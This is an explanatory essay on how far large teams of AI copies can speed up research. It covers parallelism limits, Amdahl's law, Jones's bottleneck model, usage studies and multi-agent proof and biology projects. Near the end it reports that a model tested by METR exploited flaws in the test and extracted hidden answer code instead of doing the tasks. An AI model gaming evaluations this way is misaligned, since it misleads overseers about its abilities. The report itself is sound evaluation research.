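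The experiment has to separate two kinds of diminishing returns, the waste from working in parallel (λ) and the growing difficulty of the problem (β). Giving every group the same starting point and the same amount of time helps, but a larger group will get further and so meet harder problems. Comparing how long the groups take to reach the same record would be fairer.

Another test, which Trammell's paper also suggests, is to check whether each past improvement in the contest works without the others. If so, different teams could have found them all at the same time. If most of them help only in combination with earlier ones, they probably had to come in order.

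Even if large groups do well in the contest, they may not do as well on the largest AI projects. An agent can test an idea on NanoGPT in minutes, whereas training a leading model takes months. The contest is therefore a much better test of how well agents coordinate than of how much they are slowed by steps that must happen one after another.

### Copies that think alike

In the earlier example of competing projects, fifty approaches with a 10% chance each were almost certain to produce at least one success. That calculation depended on the approaches failing for different reasons. If all copies of a model share a blind spot on half of all problems, their success rate can never rise above 50%, however many copies there are.

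Trammell considers the similarity between copies a severe limitation of today's models. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, the copies would share biases, and "a hundred Einsteins" might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein helped found the theory but never accepted the role it gave to chance, which Bohr defended against him for decades.

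The problem could extend beyond a single company's copies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, warns that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models. Individual researchers could then get more done while science as a whole slowed. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the companies turning their research over to AI.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that copies of such models would produce major discoveries. In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, a reply to Amodei's "compressed 21st century", he expected current trends to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses. Wolf writes that he was an excellent student but was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, because he could answer almost any exam question but found it very hard to challenge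 what he had learned. He thinks developers are building models of the same kind, and that tests with known answers reward the models for being like this. In his view, a great scientist would ask whether everyone is wrong, as Copernicus did.

Wolf and Amodei both think that a major discovery or two a year accounts for most scientific progress, and both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei takes the 25-year wait for CRISPR gene editing as a sign that good ideas go unpursued because there are too few talented people. Wolf thinks it shows how rarely anyone thinks of putting a familiar thing to an entirely different use. The history of CRISPR fits both explanations. If Amodei is right, a million copies of an advanced AI would have found the idea years sooner, but if Wolf is right, they might all have missed it because they had the same assumptions.

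Part of Wolf's case is now out of date. He wrote that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes AI producing hundreds of important mathematical results this way, including the solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Wolf had expected AI to find elegant proofs soon, but did not count them as the kind of breakthrough he meant. He wrote that the equivalent in Go would be inventing the game, not finding a brilliant move.

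He still has support on that narrower point. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because AI companies mostly want to know which methods train better models and care little about theory for its own sake. The objection therefore seems stronger for fundamental science than for engineering or AI research.

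Developers can also make copies less alike, because neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. They could train one group of copies mainly on physics and another on biology, or reward some copies for attacking the accepted view. Trammell expects that further training, and models that keep learning from their own experience, will eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams. Nobody has yet shown that these methods make copies of one model think as independently of each other as Einstein and Bohr did.

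Similarity has advantages too. New copies can start from the same notes, and they can exchange code and experiment logs directly. For these reasons, Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. This advantage is in some tension with the previous one, since copies that read the same notes will tend to pursue the same ideas. A team might do better to share its results but not tell some groups about each other's plans.

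Even if the jump is large, it only raises the limit. If the number of copies keeps growing, it could reach the new limit too, and progress would again depend on how quickly someone finds better ways to divide the work.

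## Which steps hold back the rest of research?

AI copies speed up only the tasks they can do, no matter how many of them work at once. A bottleneck task is a necessary step that AI does not speed up, such as running an experiment on living cells or interviewing people in person. As AI shortens the other steps, bottleneck tasks take up a growing share of the total time, until they almost entirely determine how long the research takes.

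### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it improves:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and S is how many times faster that part has become.

Suppose a study takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI takes over 38 of them instantly and at no cost. The researcher still has 62 hours of work, so output per researcher rises to at most 100/62, or about 1.6 times, its original level. An AI that did the same 38 hours of work only five times faster would already raise output to about 1.4 times its original level, so making the AI infinitely fast would add little more.

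A 16-fold gain requires AI to take over about 94 of the researcher's 100 hours, leaving about 6. A hundredfold gain, the low end of the range EconoTimes attributed to Altman, leaves one hour.

The law assumes that every study needs the same fixed amount of each task, but laboratories can, to some extent, substitute one task for another. For example, a chemist with unlimited simulations could run fewer experiments and choose them better.

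### Unlimited intelligence on some of the tasks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a model that allows for this kind of choice. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, starts from Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence and reduces it to three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines so as to make the fastest progress it can:

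pace of progress = constant × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

The combined output of all tasks depends on a number θ (theta), which is below zero. The further below zero it is, the more the weakest tasks reduce the combined output. Jones gives the example of two equally important tasks that both start with an output of 1. If one improves without limit while the other stays at 1, their ordinary average also grows without limit. With θ at −1, the combined output is their harmonic mean, which never rises above 2.

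Jones thinks θ is about −1 for research. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it was negative in all of them, with a median near −1. But they compared teams made up of different people, and nobody has measured θ by varying what machines can do. Jones also draws on experience. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate.

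About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If everything that third buys became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of it, because the other half goes on buildings, materials and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Much larger gains are possible only if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. For unlimited machine intelligence, Jones's formula for the maximum is

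maximum speed-up = (h × 2/3)^(−k), with k = (θ − 1)/θ

where h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do, and 2/3 is labour's share of spending. The result depends heavily on θ:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Fixed amounts of each task (θ → −∞) | θ = −1 | θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
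| 75% | 6 times | 36 times | 216 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

The column for fixed amounts gives the same result as Amdahl's law. The 225 and the 15 are for the same AI doing the same tasks, so any maximum quoted from this model depends mostly on the value assumed for θ.

At θ = −1, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of human researchers' tasks, however intelligent it is. If it took over 60%, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80%, ten times would be enough. The share of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how intelligent it is. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not produce a tenfold speed-up in a field where more than half of the human tasks cannot be done on a computer. He expects far larger gains in pure mathematics and software design than in drug development or particle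 physics.

The model's main weakness is its fixed list of tasks. Amodei expects AI to find methods that make slow steps unnecessary. But new tools can also create new work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall makes this point with the example of particle physics, where computers sped up key calculations enormously but people still do a large share of the important tasks.

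### What scientists use AI for

The model needs data on which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (5 November 2026), with Jones, Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff as lead authors, is one attempt to collect some. It covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, with 128,914 in the general Claude apps and 78,135 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the sample includes only people on personal plans.

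*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박정환, 2026) describes the method. A language model checked whether each session was scientific research and matched it to an entry in SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields and 318 subfields. Althoff and Cristian Alamos had also used a language model to build SciNet, which they based on the US Labor Department's database of occupations. On 5,000 invented transcripts with known answers, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time, the right subfield 74% and the right task 69%. The results are therefore fairly reliable for fields and broad groups of tasks, but much less reliable for single tasks.

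Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning, who are 1.2% of researchers, accounted for 15.2%. Chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than would be expected from their share of researchers.

Use also differed from the way researchers spend their time:

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
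|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, mostly people in the life and health sciences who already used AI. They ranked ideas as most important for research results and data gathering second, and these are the two activities in the table for which scientists used Claude least. The gap in ideas may be smaller than it looks, because scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labelled as something else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) attributes this caveat to Anthropic, which also noted that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves.

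The next day, OpenAI published a similar study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. When the academics were looking for a direction, they often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. OpenAI was studying its own customers too, and 98% of those who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

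Both companies counted sessions or messages, which are a poor measure of time saved. A scientist may send twenty messages about one paragraph, then save a week of programming with a single message.

### From hours to output

Anthropic also examined how much more research scientists could produce on the same budget. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) gives the fullest account of the assumptions. Survey respondents rated AI's possible involvement on a five-step scale from no use to full automation. Anthropic matched those steps to tasks using ratings of how well AI should be able to do each one, which a language model produced by comparing tasks in pairs. On this basis, today's AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. These figures are based on judgements about what AI could do, not on timings of actual work.

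The study then puts a price on the AI. A researcher costs $95 an hour and an agent $30, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour, so $6 of AI replaces $95 of labour. The results for three levels of ability are:

| What AI does | Computational fields | Laboratory fields |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do now, if everyone used it | Statistics 2.02 times, computer science 1.96 times | Chemistry 1.41 times |
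| 75% of the non-physical work | Computer science about 8 times, statistics about 7 times | 2 to 3 times |
| All of the non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

Anthropic presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the scenarios do not fully account for spending on equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses.

The ceiling of 16 comes entirely from the price, since $95 is about 16 times $6. Halving the price of AI would raise the ceiling to 32. A lower price would help much less in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' hours.

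If 40% of the hours go to work that AI cannot do, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2.5 times, even if AI is free. The scenario's 3 to 4 times must therefore assume that plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce laboratory work. Jones's formula, with θ at −1 and AI at the study's price of a sixteenth of the cost of labour, gives a speed-up of 3.3 times. With free AI it gives 6.25 times, still less than the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects in biology. To reach tenfold, robots or new methods would have to take over about a fifth of the physical work if they and the AI were free, and nearly four-fifths at the study's price. Amodei's estimate therefore depends at least as much on changing how laboratories work as on how intelligent the copies are.

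These figures all measure hours of labour and exclude waiting time, so a laboratory could triple its output without completing any one project in a third of the time.

AI could also free up researchers' time, a possible gain that the scenarios leave out. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4% of their time on teaching, reviewing and other non-research work. If AI took over a quarter of that work and researchers spent the freed time on research, their research hours would rise to about 1.4 times their current level.

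### What has happened so far

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomized trial, which is better evidence about real output than any scenario. From March 2026, the company gave two months of access to Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not adopted coding agents, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers.

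Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so some of the extra projects may still produce one. The two groups also differed less than the design suggests, because many in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, 42% of those with access used AI, against 35% of the others. A 14% rise in new projects is quite large for such a small difference. Even so, the trial fits with a bottleneck, since coding agents made it easier to start projects but so far haven't led to more finished papers.

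Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and several universities, found something similar when they surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, which in a 40-hour week would raise output to about 1.2 times its previous level. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI had made hypotheses easier to produce but the experiments to test them still took as long.

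### Checking what AI produces

AI also creates a bottleneck, because someone has to check whether its output is right. The scientists in Google's survey spent substantial time on this. In OpenAI's study, the academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. That share isn't an error rate, because some follow-ups only ask for a clearer explanation and scientists can also check an answer without sending another message.

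Checking AI's work limits the gain more as AI does more of the research. If researchers spend one hour checking for every ten hours of work AI takes over, the maximum gain falls only from 1.6 times to 1.5 when AI takes over 38% of the work. When AI takes over 94%, the maximum falls from about 16 times to about 6, because checking is then the researcher's largest remaining task.

Jones expects researchers to add verification tasks wherever one mistake can ruin the result, as in designing a rocket. He thinks AI that can verify its own work may be critical for giving it a larger share of research. Copies can easily check one another's work, but copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors.

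In theoretical computer science, papers have become easy to write but remain hard to judge. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

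The conference's experimental rules limit each person to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The rules put some of the burden back on authors, who now risk their reputations if a paper is weak and must show that they can explain it, but they don't add experts to judge 1,665 papers.

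### How far computer-checked proof helps

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the checking. If a proof is written in the language Lean, a program can verify every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which a referee reading one line a second, day and night, would have needed more than six months to finish. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

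Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written at the top. People still have to check that this is the statement they meant, which is easy for a famous conjecture and harder for a new theorem with a page of new definitions. They also have to decide whether the result is new and worth knowing. When OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, five outside experts still reviewed it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on.

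Machine-checked proofs would relieve STOC reviewers of their most tedious job, verifying long arguments line by line. They wouldn't help with authors who don't understand their own papers, so the videos would still be useful.

Most of science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A program can confirm that a statistical result follows from a set of measurements, but it can't detect contaminated samples. Biologists usually discover contamination by repeating the experiment, which takes up scarce laboratory time.

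## What have large teams of AI agents done so far?

Teams of hundreds or thousands of AI agents have solved famous mathematical problems in days and searched a large set of laboratory data in minutes. Their clearest successes come from work that can be split into parts and checked by a computer. It is harder to tell how much the size of the teams contributed, because the companies behind the largest projects have reported few comparisons with smaller teams.

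### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million prizes in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

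According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They then set a new internal model to work on all the prize problems still open, along with some easier problems. The agents worked in groups and could exchange messages within their group. To cover both possible answers on Navier–Stokes, the researchers asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can blow up.

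The agents solved an easier problem first. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, can blow up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect and share each group's most useful ideas. With this guidance, a group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

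Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress, and that OpenAI denies this.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 of them ran the whole time, each sent about three messages an hour. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, 130 billion tokens equal about 1,000 years of one researcher's work. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which would make the Navier–Stokes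 share about $6.5 million.

### How many agents were needed?

OpenAI's account doesn't show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. During the same few days, the researchers also switched to a version of the model with more training, supplied the Euler solution and passed ideas between groups. Any of these could have mattered more than the number of agents.

Smaller efforts have also produced major results. The Euler proof took about a hundredth as many agents, although OpenAI had counted Euler among the easier problems. One mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but may have run many copies at once, so that proof doesn't show how few agents are enough. A direct test would be to give Navier–Stokes to a smaller team with the same model and hints.

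### The same theorem twice

Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem twice, which comes closer to a direct comparison. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages, so the agents' task was to translate a known proof into Lean.

In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the proof. Any agent could break a statement into smaller ones, and any other agent could check the map to see which of them were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work. Prove2Me is a good example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

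*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second run, which used a much larger team with more general tools. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
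| Coordination | Prove2Me and a human researcher | Shared database and a lead agent |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The second team finished in about a ninth of the time because it wrote roughly three times as many tokens an hour as the first and needed only a third as many in total. Having more agents can plausibly explain only the higher hourly output. The lower total probably reflects the better model and a considerable head start, because Anthropic gave the team a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 smaller results from the September proof.

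More than ten times as many agents produced text only about three times as fast. Many agents were probably waiting for Lean to check a file, or for another agent to prove something they needed. Hardware also caused problems. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this.

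A known proof is also unusually easy to divide among agents, because someone has already worked out the steps. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result. The result does show that a thousand agents can work together for a day without human direction, which is a separate skill from finding a new proof.

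### Thirty-two minutes of biology

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the research institute Scripps Research used a large team of AI agents to analyze laboratory data. Scientists had used CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 disease-linked genes in mouse brains and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). The difficulty was interpreting so many measurements.

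The project used 1,946 agents, almost one per gene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), the agents analysed how cells had responded, searched the scientific literature and linked the two. The system then combined their findings into a map connecting genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible biological mechanisms, and the whole process took 32 minutes.

Biologists compared the team's reports with those of a single agent without knowing which was which. They preferred the team's version 75% of the time, based on how new the explanations were, how well the evidence supported them and how urgently they deserved follow-up. The team had a clear advantage in what experts find convincing, but nobody yet knows how many of its explanations are true because they haven't been tested in the laboratory.

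PerturbAI estimates that people would need months to a year for the same work, but this is not based on a timed comparison. The company assumes that people would do the analysis and reading one piece after another, and much of the contrast comes from that assumption. If all 1,946 agents were busy for the full 32 minutes, they did about 1,040 hours of work in total, or half a year of 40-hour weeks. A hundred biologists could also divide the genes among themselves and finish far sooner than one.

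PerturbAI took months to produce the data, and each lead still needs its own experiment, so the agents shortened only the analysis. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) notes that the preprint shows no wider gain in scientific productivity.

### Experiments that vary the size of the team

Researchers have also run controlled tests, mostly with far fewer agents. The strongest evidence in favour of teams comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared agents that shared notes in a common folder with the same number of agents working separately, counting the separate agents as successful if any one of them succeeded. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, ten communicating agents did about as well as forty separate ones, and the advantage grew with the size of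 the team.

Teams of four also beat previous records on two research-like tasks. One was to pack irregular shapes made of squares as tightly as possible. The other was to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best agent working alone.

Even so, the largest teams solved only about 8% of the ARC-AGI-3 tasks. Park and colleagues also found that separate agents may do better than teams when computing power is scarce or when there is no clear measure of progress. The second condition seriously limits the use of teams, because a new theory of Alzheimer's disease lacks the kind of score that every agent can see when working on a packing program.

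Other experiments found less benefit from adding agents. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) gave six multi-agent systems and a single agent the same tools and the same ten tests. At most one of the six beat the single agent, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points lower while costing more. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of up to seven agents. Costs rose roughly in line with complexity, but accuracy peaked at a design of intermediate complexity. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave agents a series of tasks and a memory of earlier ones. With one model, a team of three overtook a team of five, and with another, a team of five overtook a team of seven.

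Some of these results may already be out of date. Lin used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Both *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* and Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that teams help only when the underlying model is good enough. Li also found that the best team size depends on the type of task, and that oversized teams perform worse mainly because of the effort of coordinating.

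Newer models show signs of coordinating better. For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the teams grew, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly sharing files. Only Sonnet 5 shared code and still got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, regardless of the model or how Anthropic organized the team.

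Yet for $20,000, 16 agents had already written a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the compiler can build the Linux operating system. Feedback probably explains much of the difference from the games. An agent can run the compiler to see whether Linux builds, but it has no similar test for whether a game is fun.

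Searching for security flaws is also easy to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for flaws in 15 software projects and discuss them on a shared forum. The team found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. About half of the team's flaws were outside the code assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the team's main advantage was that it could search elsewhere.

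### Where the extra agents go to waste

Trammell sees similarity between copies as a severe weakness, and it appeared repeatedly in Anthropic's experiments. In one, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another, Anthropic asked each member of a team to create something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though team members could talk to each other.

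*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding agents brought diminishing returns whether teams were identical or mixed, although mixed teams kept improving for longer. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, which a developer can estimate from a small trial. For some teams, the formula gives a fixed limit beyond which new agents only repeat what others have found.

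Agents also fail to pass on what they know. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Dividing a problem among several agents can therefore make the result worse when one agent could easily take in all the facts.

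*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

### Speed or ability?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from experiments with teams of AI agents that adding more agents mainly adds speed. In his reading of the data, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds much better ways to divide up those problems.

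His main evidence is a comparison of the measured gains from adding agents with the gains assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. He treats the improvement from one agent to ten as one unit, then extends each curve to a billion agents. At that scale, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the measurements.

A simple example shows how such a gap can arise. Call the gain from going from one agent to ten one unit. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a test score, a billion agents gain nine units. If the benefit grows with the square root of the number of agents (a λ of 0.5), they gain about 15,000. The two curves look similar for small teams, and nobody has run a billion agents, so the conclusion rests on a very long extrapolation. Test scores also can't rise above 100%, so curves drawn from them will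 eventually flatten, however much the extra agents would speed up research, which has no such ceiling on its pace.

Park and colleagues report that a team can reliably solve a task that no single agent can. This is a gain in ability, so it also counts against a strict version of Naam's claim. Naam accepts that there is less experimental data than he would like. He lists measurements to watch and makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he treats as a natural experiment that could change his mind.

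The economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's essay on his blog and ten days later gave a far more optimistic view in *A golden age of science is coming* (Smith, 2026). He argues that science will speed up even if huge teams of agents turn out to be poor at solving single problems, because agents can work on many different questions at once. Until now, the supply of talented people has limited the number of researchers. If an agent can work as an independent researcher, the limit becomes the number of chips.

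Smith adds that copies avoid a drawback of expanding the human workforce. He cites research by Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate that the growth of the US research sector lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%, because the most able people tend to become researchers first. Copies of a model, by contrast, are all equally able. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, this decline in ability caused part of the historical fall in research productivity, and ideas may not be getting harder to find as quickly as one would infer from the raw figures.

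The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Naam accepts that agents can solve many problems faster and Smith leaves open whether they can collaborate on one. OpenAI's September effort partly supports Smith. By trying many problems at once, the company discovered that the Euler problem was within reach, so it knew where to send the other agents. But in mathematics an agent can follow up an idea immediately. In the mouse-brain project, nearly 2,000 agents explored many questions in parallel, and following up their answers now means waiting for laboratory experiments.

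## What do trends in AI ability say about professional work?

The best AI models now complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working week, and the length of task they can manage is doubling every three to four months. Forecasters use this trend to estimate when a copy could carry out a months-long project alone. But the trend describes programming much better than law, design or management, and if a copy fails half the time, someone still has to check its work.

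### How METR measures ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

To measure a task's length, METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR uses an expert's estimate for some tasks because it has no reliable timings for them. One task, which takes people about eight hours according to Understanding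 AI, is to speed up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for Nvidia chips.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster. Doing many short jobs doesn't lengthen a model's horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The time horizon therefore measures the ability to complete work in which each step depends on earlier ones, an ability that extra copies can't easily supply.

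### The newest measurements

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

In 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months. Growth has been faster since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the larger set that METR introduced in January 2026.

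By then the tests were becoming too easy. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, as METR noted in its February 2026 progress report, so the best models failed few of them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cheating made a later measurement even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

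In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes much longer and more open-ended work. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, this update produced both the figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Even people close to the data have found the pace hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. For someone working 40 hours a week, this revision raised the forecast from about three days of work to more than two weeks.

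### Tasks of several months by 2028?

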